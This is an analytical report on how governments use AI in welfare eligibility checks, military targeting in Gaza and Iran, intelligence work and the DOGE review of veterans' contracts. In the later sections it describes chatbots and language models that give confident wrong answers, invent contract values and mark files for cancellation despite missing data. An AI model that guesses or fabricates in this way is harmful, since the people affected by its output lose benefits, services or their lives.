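The same law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. This requirement generally starts in January 2027. States will also have to recheck many people's eligibility every six months instead of once a year. If each check wrongly removed 2 percent of eligible people, and the mistakes were independent, about 6 percent would lose coverage at least once in three years of annual checks, compared with about 11 percent if the checks were twice a year.

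States must first use records they already have, such as wages and medical bills, to try to confirm that people comply. If the records don't confirm it, they ask the person for proof. States are giving some of these time-consuming tasks to AI, a health policy analyst told Axios, and some have chatbots that answer questions about eligibility. Maryland won federal grants for several AI projects, including tools to streamline work checks for Medicaid and food aid, according to The Center Square's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten*. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone they don't qualify may harm them without producing a decision they can appeal.

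A person can also comply by earning 80 times the federal minimum hourly wage, or US$580, in a month. Employers typically report wages by the quarter, so a total of US$1,740 doesn't show whether someone earned US$580 every month or all of it in one month. Medical bills can show that someone is too ill to work, but they may not yet include a new diagnosis.

Nebraska introduced its Medicaid work requirement early. In NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), Eli McCreary, then 64 and recently diagnosed with kidney cancer, said a hospital had called to tell him he was no longer insured. A call centre then told him he had not met the work requirement. The law exempts people with serious or complex medical conditions, so his cancer diagnosis should at least have prompted a closer look before his coverage ended.

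Arkansas tried work requirements for health coverage in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the programme. A survey by Harvard researchers found that over 95 percent of the people targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Automation could prevent many such losses by finding proof that people would otherwise have to send in. States could let software approve people on its own but require staff to investigate before anyone loses coverage. Patients would then keep their treatment while the agency resolved gaps in the records.

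### Did automation cause New Zealand's wrongful suspensions?

New Zealand passed a law in 2025 that requires its Ministry of Social Development to review many people's benefits at least once every 52 weeks. According to the bill's explanatory note, automated decision-making would handle parts of the reviews and free staff for other work. After the law took effect in March 2026, the ministry wrongly stopped some people's payments, though the software was not necessarily to blame.

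News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) traces the trouble to two other causes. The law listed payments that the ministry could not suspend during a review, but it left out the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills. The omission affected 14,862 pensioners and veterans. A clerk who followed the law exactly could have stopped the same payments. Separately, so many people returned review forms at once that staff did not process them all before the deadline, and some people who had replied still lost payments. The ministry can't say how many, because it would have to look through individual files. The minister responsible, Louise Upston, had told Parliament that no main benefits had been wrongly cut.

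Ricardo Menéndez March, a Green member of parliament, blamed an algorithmic system that "spams beneficiaries" without enough people to deal with the replies. The Public Service Association, a trade union, blamed hurried lawmaking and staff cuts in its statement *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), and warned that more automation could make things worse. The two explanations are compatible, because software can send notices much faster than a shrinking staff can read the replies, and automation may well have enlarged the backlog. But nobody has shown that a program misjudged anyone's eligibility, and better AI would not have put the winter payment on the list. The ministry could have prevented the second failure with a simple rule to keep paying anyone whose form had arrived until someone had read it.

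## What is known about AI target selection in Gaza?

Most of what the public knows about how Israel's military used AI to choose targets in Gaza comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, and the military denies the most serious parts of their account. By contrast, courts and journalists have been able to study some welfare systems through case files and code.

The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli forces have since killed more than 73,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza health authorities cited in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026). The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the main reports on Israel's targeting software. The reports describe Lavender, which rates people; the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which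 suggests buildings to attack; and "Where's Daddy?", which tracks people to their homes.

### The steps from data to strike

A military that uses target-selection software first collects data such as phone records and drone video. The software scores people or buildings by how closely they resemble known targets, and officers choose which to pursue, often by setting a minimum score. They then locate each target, estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and approve or reject the strike. After a strike, they assess what it hit.

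Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional man called Christo through this process. His phone enters a watched area and sends a text in a regional dialect, which software translates as "launching soon". The duty translator is unavailable. Another program rates how likely Christo is to belong to the enemy army and gives him 7 out of 10, just enough to class him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. Some of it is social media posts that software has also translated, so the analyst may repeat the software's mistakes.

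### How Lavender rated people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in earlier wars the military had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, and officers had built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, the military decided to mark every member of Hamas's military wing for attack at home. It didn't know who most of the junior members were, so it used Lavender to identify them.

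Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Developers train the model on data about some confirmed militants and a much larger group of people whose status they don't know. The model then scores everyone by their statistical similarity to the confirmed militants. Because the training data has no confirmed civilians, the model may not reliably distinguish a militant from a cousin who calls the same people.

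One officer said Lavender's training examples also included civil defence workers, because the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. This would have raised the scores of other civilians with similar phone habits. Lavender also wrongly marked police officers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. A senior officer, called B. in the article, said most of its mistakes came from militants handing their phones to someone else. A better scoring method would not fix those mistakes if the military's records still linked the phone to its old owner.

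About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that it had marked 90 percent of them correctly. According to the officers, the military then let them act on its output without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why it had marked someone. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check could catch the error if a militant's wife was using his phone, but not if his brother was.

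Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. At 20 seconds per person, one officer working eight hours a day could have approved them all in 26 days. The list had no fixed length, and B. said it peaked at 37,000. On days when the military ran short of targets, officers lowered the minimum score to get more.

### How officers turned names into strikes

"Where's Daddy?" and similar programs tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

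Officers usually attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which could destroy a whole house, to conserve the more expensive guided ones. The military says most of the munitions it used in strikes were guided. Both could be true if these attacks were an exception. One officer said the military allowed them to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and another put the limit at 15. B. said the limit later fell to five, then rose again. For senior commanders, it was sometimes more than 100. One officer said the military had approved about 300 civilian deaths in an attack on a Hamas brigade commander, Ayman Nofal.

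+972 Magazine reported that automated software miscounted the civilians in each house, and that the target was sometimes not there when the bomb fell because nobody had checked in real time.

### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published before the Lavender report, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel recommended places to bomb, including the private homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but an AI-based unit produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

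The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, an average of about 430 a day. In 2014 it attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days, an average of at most 122 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the new war's total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. These totals don't show how many targets came from the Gospel.

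Some buildings were on the target list for reasons other than misidentification by software. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the military called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Former officers said the military attacked them mainly to put pressure on Gaza's population. Each target file also listed the expected number of civilian deaths. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file listed five or fewer.

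### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say that both reports misdescribe the software. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) say that an analyst must independently examine every suggestion and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. They say a commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage in each case.

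Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers broke the rules or treated a few seconds' look as an examination. The denial that the military had a tool for predicting who was a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, described software that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said. He didn't name Lavender, and he added that people made the final decisions.

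Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce more targets. The main disagreement is about how thoroughly analysts check them. Records of how long analysts spent on each file and how many suggestions they rejected would do much to settle this, but the IDF's statement includes neither.

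The legality of the strikes is also disputed. The IDF argues that members of an armed group are lawful targets, that commanders must judge expected civilian harm by what they know before a strike, and so that a strike isn't unlawful just because software helped find the target. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender led to systematic violations. The IDF is right that a score can be the start of a proper investigation, so evidence about the software alone can't show that a particular strike was unlawful. But if the officers are telling the truth, there was often no further investigation, which would be the same legal problem if the list of targets had been written by hand.

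### What does a 10 percent error rate mean?

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of them, it wrongly marked 3,700. Its reported precision, as the term is used for fraud scores, was therefore 90 percent. A system can be this precise and still endanger thousands of people, even though 3,700 is only about 0.16 percent of Gaza's population.

The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a 95 percent range of about 2,400 to 5,000. Lowering the minimum score would probably have made the list less accurate. For example, if the original minimum marked 20,000 people, 10 percent of them wrongly, and a lower one added 17,000, 30 percent of them wrongly, the full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, an error rate of 19 percent.

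It is also unclear what the staff counted as a mistake. +972 Magazine describes the test in one place as identifying "affiliation with Hamas" and in another as identifying members of its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might count as affiliated with Hamas but not as a member of its military wing.

The error rate doesn't count the militants Lavender missed, because the sample contained only people it had marked. If 33,300 people on the list were militants, the system would have missed 6,700 if Gaza had 40,000 militants in total, or 16,700 if it had 50,000.

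It also doesn't show how many of the 3,700 the military attacked. B. said the strikes on homes killed thousands of people. But another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the military gave general approval for Lavender about two weeks into the war and began tracking everyone on the list some weeks later. If E. is right, many of these attacks happened before Lavender was most widely used.

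### Who chose how many civilians could die?

The error rate also leaves out everyone else in the house. Suppose the military carries out 1,000 strikes, each of which kills one marked man and the same number of civilian bystanders:

| Share wrongly marked | Bystanders killed per strike | Wrongly marked men killed | Bystanders killed | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
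| None | 5 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Perfect identification would save 100 civilians, or 600 if the military cancelled the 100 mistaken strikes instead of finding other targets. Reducing bystander deaths per strike from five to one would save 4,000.

According to the officers, people set the limit on civilian deaths, and other armed forces have set much lower limits. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped direct the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, said that the limit there for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. The IDF denies that it approved civilian deaths by category. If it did, commanders and their legal advisers made that decision, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed it.

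The share of civilians among the dead does not measure how often Lavender was wrong. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast transcript, mentions an Israeli intelligence database implying that 83 percent of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. If an attack on a house kills one militant and ten civilians, 91 percent of the dead are civilians even if the software identified the militant correctly.

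### What later reporting confirmed or changed

In September 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) still said that Israel "reportedly" used AI and other digital tools to help decide whom or what to attack. The evidence has since improved more for some claims than for others. Abraham said in the podcast that *The New York Times* had later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant, making that limit one of the better supported figures. The claim of a 20-second review rests mainly on B.'s description of his own work, and other officers may have taken longer.

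The documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, premiered in September 2026. In *‘NAZA’*, its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so not all 24 are new witnesses. According to Balmer, officers in the film said that the military collected data from thousands of hacked phones, and that a child's phone picking up the words "daddy's home" could be enough to trigger a strike. The directors say that in many cases the target turned out not to be there. The IDF had not commented on the film when Balmer's report appeared. Its statement, updated the following month, still denies that the software selects targets.

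The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reports that Unit 8200 trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages so that it could understand spoken Arabic. The IDF declined to answer questions about the model. Such a model could misread slang or a joke, and an officer who saw only its summary would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

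Some critics now focus more on the software's speed than on its mistakes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The head of the military reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The military did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI helped close the gap, and that killing on such a scale would have been impossible without it.

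That probably goes too far for the bombing as a whole, since Israel had picked out high-rise buildings for attack in earlier wars and did not need scores for individual people to find them. It is more convincing for the homes of junior militants. By the officers' account, Lavender marked 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. If one officer needed a working day to build a case against one person, 100 officers would need 370 working days to cover that many.

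## What part did AI play in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. American forces had meant to attack a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been part of the base, and the US military's target records still listed it as a military site.

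The military was using AI on a large scale to plan its strikes, but most of the evidence suggests that the mistake began with people, who had listed the site years earlier and never corrected the entry. AI seems to have contributed later, when staff relied on software to catch errors they had not checked for themselves.

### How many people died?

The missile struck at about 10:45 a.m., according to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Published death tolls differ, partly because some count only children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths (168 children and 14 adults), according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, Ali and Stewart (2026) reported for Reuters. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*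 (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports at least 165 civilian deaths.

Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in June that the strike had killed almost 200 people, including 120 children. Bloomberg's count of children rose to at least 123 in September, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. AP (2026) gave a more cautious figure of over 100 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on published lists of victims with details on body bags and caskets, so at least part of the Iranian record has outside support.

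### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main decision-support system for targeting. It shows satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen, where users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The system can also suggest targets and help choose the munitions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, scans and summarises documents for it.

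Accounts differ on how much the language model Claude contributed to choosing targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be true if officers turned many of those points into targets.

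A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check takes an analyst one hour, checking them all would take 125 analysts working an eight-hour shift each.

Nobody needed AI to find the site in Minab, however. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, so Maven's trouble recognising objects in images, which Air Force Times describes, probably had little to do with this strike. The pace may still have mattered, because analysts busy with new targets had less time to recheck old ones.

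### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base on the same site, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's reporting. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

An intelligence analyst noticed the change years before the war. Manson's sources said the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. The military reviewed the site repeatedly over the following years but did not correct the database.

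That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies on people to enter updates by hand. At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on images have never been connected to it. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but The Decoder reports that the replacement is years behind schedule and that a government watchdog pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

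*The New York Times* reported that targeting staff used seven-year-old images. Those images would date from about 2019, when the fence had already been visible from space for three years. If the report is right, old images can't fully explain the mistake. Staff may have seen a fenced building beside a naval base, found it labelled as military in the database, and had no reason to doubt the label.

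Both databases, MIDB and MARS, displayed warnings that information about Iranian targets had to be updated before use, according to Xinhua. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", Common Dreams reported. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists.

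Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets as the war approached. Staff first updated the targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. That order was reasonable, but it didn't justify attacking targets they hadn't yet checked. Commanders could have struck the launchers and left the older fixed sites until someone had checked them.

The military had already learned how long such updates take. From 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, intelligence staff spent more than a year updating several thousand old targets there. If they updated 3,000 in 12 months, updating 1,000 targets in Iran at the same rate would take four months, so the work would have to begin well before a war.

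American targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, according to The Decoder. US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is not clear whether it ordered vetting.

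### Did staff cuts contribute?

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. A group of senators wrote that budget and personnel cuts had deprived commands of "crucial resources", according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive. The cuts affected Central Command and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had written into law in 2022 to help reduce deaths from American strikes. AP also reported that work had stopped on updating no-strike lists, which identify protected places such as schools and hospitals. Central Command denied part of this account.

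The error in the target database predated the staff cuts by years. Several reviews had missed it, and the center had existed for several years without anyone correcting the entry. A larger staff might still have found the school, so the cuts probably removed one more chance to catch the mistake.

### Did people trust Maven too much?

Some critics blamed AI within days of the strike. Officials told *The New York Times* in March that the cause was probably a common human error rather than new technology. Albergotti reached the same conclusion and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

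Later reporting supports only part of that argument. Albergotti wrote that officials had failed to recognise changes in the satellite images, but one analyst had recognised them. The failure was that this information did not get into the target database. Albergotti had raised a similar possibility, that analysts knew about the school but did not add it.

Bloomberg's account of the inquiry in September gave AI a larger role. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting had all contributed to the strike. Personnel had expected Maven to flag inconsistencies in the data. This is a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the machine has not reported it.

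The absence of an alert is reassuring only if the software would have raised one for a civilian site. Suppose 20 of 1,000 listed sites are civilian. A tool with recent images flags 18 of them and raises no false alarms, so two of the 982 unflagged sites, or 0.2 percent, are civilian. A tool with only the old records flags nothing, so 2 percent of the unflagged sites are civilian. In both cases, an officer would see no alert for most sites.

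Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in the system. That is a fair answer to the question of who mislabelled the school, but it does not settle whether Maven made the age of the record clear or was supposed to detect such conflicts. If Palantir had never promised such a check, the fault lay with whoever let staff assume that there was one. If the check existed and failed, the company and the officials who accepted the software would share responsibility for the failure. (Legal liability is a separate matter.)

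Software can therefore work as programmed on bad data while its users rely on it too much. Blaming people rather than AI overlooks this possibility. People decided how much checking to do, and their expectations of the software may have influenced that decision.

### Why is the full inquiry still missing?

The military quickly worked out that the missile was American. According to Cohen, it had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, and they pointed to US responsibility. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) noted that the military's early findings contradicted President Donald Trump's public claims.

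Analysts usually go on to a third stage, in which they review all the relevant images and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. One of Cohen's sources said that Pentagon leaders were "in damage control" and wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment like the one that had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But a US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

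Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, had assigned that investigation to an Air Force general from outside the command. The general submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official later said the delay arose because investigators had to examine failures that went back years.

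The Pentagon had still not published the report by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months. Trump had told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

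Much of the known story comes from anonymous officials, who may want to protect themselves or their agencies. Without the full report and its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether Central Command vetted the site, which commanders bypassed the warnings, or why earlier reviews left the entry unchanged. They also cannot tell what Maven displayed when someone selected the site or whether its recommendations moved the base higher on the list, which are the details that matter most for judging AI's role. Records of what users saw and clicked could show whether anyone had a real opportunity to notice the error.

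### What has the military changed?

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April. Manson reports that the unpublished doctrine calls for standardised intelligence to be shared across the whole targeting system, so that staff do not depend on local databases.

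Using more AI is a sensible response to this failure. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, The Decoder reports. This would be quick even for thousands of sites, and it might well have flagged the school in Minab. It would be less reliable for a new school, or one in a place with poor online maps. If the software raised no alert for sites it had no information about, staff could repeat the mistake of treating the lack of an alert as proof that a site was military.

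### Which single change would have broken the chain?

Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would have been the most direct fix. Someone had already identified the school, and staff would have had almost seven years to correct the entry without the pressure of a war. But the connection would have helped only with sites an analyst had commented on.

A stronger safeguard would have been a rule requiring someone to compare a fixed site's record with a recent image before adding the site to a strike list. This could have worked even if the 2019 note had been lost, because images from the previous December showed people in the schoolyard. A hurried officer could still have misread the images, so the rule would not have guaranteed the children's safety.

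The rule would have reduced the number of targets available on the first day. Delay would be a serious problem with a missile launcher, which might fire or drive away, but a strike on a naval base that had stood in the same place for more than a decade could have waited. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war already require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told reporters there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

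Better AI could have made that check faster, and might have noticed the school without the analyst's note. But commanders had already bypassed warnings that the information was out of date, so another alert would have saved the school only if they had stopped to investigate.

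## Are today's more capable AI models good enough?

The averaging formulas and fraud scores of the 2010s were crude compared with the AI models that governments can buy in late 2026. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Officials can reasonably expect such models to read a benefit file competently. Whether an agency should let them decide the claim also depends on what the file contains and whether anyone would notice a mistake.

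### Why a proof is easier to trust than a benefit decision

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hobbyists have had similar success using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits AI because software can compare the result with the original game.

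Automatic checks can make up for many errors. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, its attempts are independent, and a checker rejects every wrong answer. After 50 attempts, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one correct answer has passed. Without a checker, someone who took the first answer would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Benefit offices and targeting staff rarely have such a checker. Sometimes the necessary records are missing, as fortnightly pay records were under Robodebt. In other cases the facts are disputed, as when a claimant denies living with a partner and a neighbour insists that they share a home, and there may be no document to settle it. When an agency wrongly refuses a claim, the mistake may come to light months later on appeal, or never.

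### How often do leading models guess?

A model that lacks the facts can still be useful if it reports that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

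The denominator includes questions the model declined to answer. A rate of 100 percent would mean the model never declined to answer, and a rate of zero would mean it never gave a wrong answer.

Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

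A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions it does not answer correctly, including those it declines. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59 percent. It gives wrong answers to 177 of the other 300 questions and declines 123, so about 20 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model answers only 500 questions correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4 percent. It gives 20 wrong answers and declines 480 questions, so fewer than 4 percent of its answers are wrong. The second model would be safer for an agency with enough staff to handle the 480 declined questions. An agency that had dismissed those staff might prefer the first model, but would get almost nine times as many wrong answers.

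The test measures what models can recall, but an official would normally give a model the relevant file. A model that guesses at an obscure date might still copy an income figure correctly from a payslip. The rates are most relevant when the payslip is missing, because the model should then report that the figure is missing instead of making one up.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship dates from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen first reported it for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and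 wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's account of who described what. Four anonymous sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to produce it. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but in CNN's wording the analyst wrote the report and officials found the problem.)

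CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not specify where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, so outsiders can't tell whether a leading model or an old one made the mistake. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

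The manifest and the analyst's question would be the best evidence of how the chatbot contributed to the error. If the manifest plainly listed farm machinery, a better model would probably have read it correctly. But if it listed vacuum pumps, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, the right answer may have been that their purpose could not be determined from the manifest. The analyst may also have asked a leading question, such as which weapons programme the parts were for. A more capable model might have challenged the assumption that they were for weapons, but it could also have produced a more persuasive case for it.

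The US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models. A rule requiring every report to name the AI tool used and attach the original evidence would have let officers check the claim against the manifest before they sent aircraft.

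### How a language model marked veterans' contracts for cancellation

More is known about an AI tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used in 2025, because the newsroom ProPublica obtained its code and the contracts it flagged. President Donald Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, built the tool after joining the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that they seemed unnecessary.

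The program first asked a language model to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, then asked whether the contract was munchable. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI's models could by then accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

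The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at US$34 million each, although some were worth as little as US$35,000. Those false values total US$37.4 billion. Some errors arose because the model picked an irrelevant number from the page, and others because it had an outdated version of the contract. A better model would have picked fewer irrelevant numbers. But the correct values were already in public databases, so the program did not need a language model to find them. A simple check for repeated values would also have shown that something was wrong.

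For one contract, the model returned "not found" in every field and still marked it munchable. The stated reason was a lack of evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Robodebt had treated missing replies in much the same way. Whichever model a program uses, it can avoid this error with a rule that sends any file with missing information to a person.

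Other errors came from the instructions. Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but he did not explain which services a hospital needs to provide that care, so the model marked internet service for cancellation. It also flagged more than 500 contracts for work that he had described in the prompt as easy for VA staff to take over, although the VA had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. ProPublica found that the prompt included corrections only for past cases in which the tool had failed to flag a contract. Lavingia said that one set of changes probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that the tool was not aggressive enough.

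The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that the problem with DOGE's use of AI was the aims of the people behind it rather than the machines. That explains the one-sided corrections better than it explains the invented contract values, which served no one's aims. A more capable model given the same prompt might have followed the prompt's bias more consistently.

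ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This does not prove that the AI caused those cancellations. Lavingia said nobody cancelled a contract without human review and VA staff corrected the false values. The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions, and the VA did not disclose how many of the flagged contracts it had cancelled. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

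### Can language models apply benefit rules?

A language model should be better at applying a published rule than at judging whether a hospital needs a service. Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tested this on SNAP and Medicaid rules in seven states and published the results in *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Digital Government Hub, 2025).

In the first experiment, three systems answered eligibility questions without any official documents. In the second, one of them, GPT-4o, had the state policy manuals and answered 19 questions about each of 12 state programmes, 228 in total. Reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. They judged completeness in both experiments, whether the information was current and applied to the right state in the first, and accuracy in the second.

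| Model | Official manual supplied? | Current and state-specific, or accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
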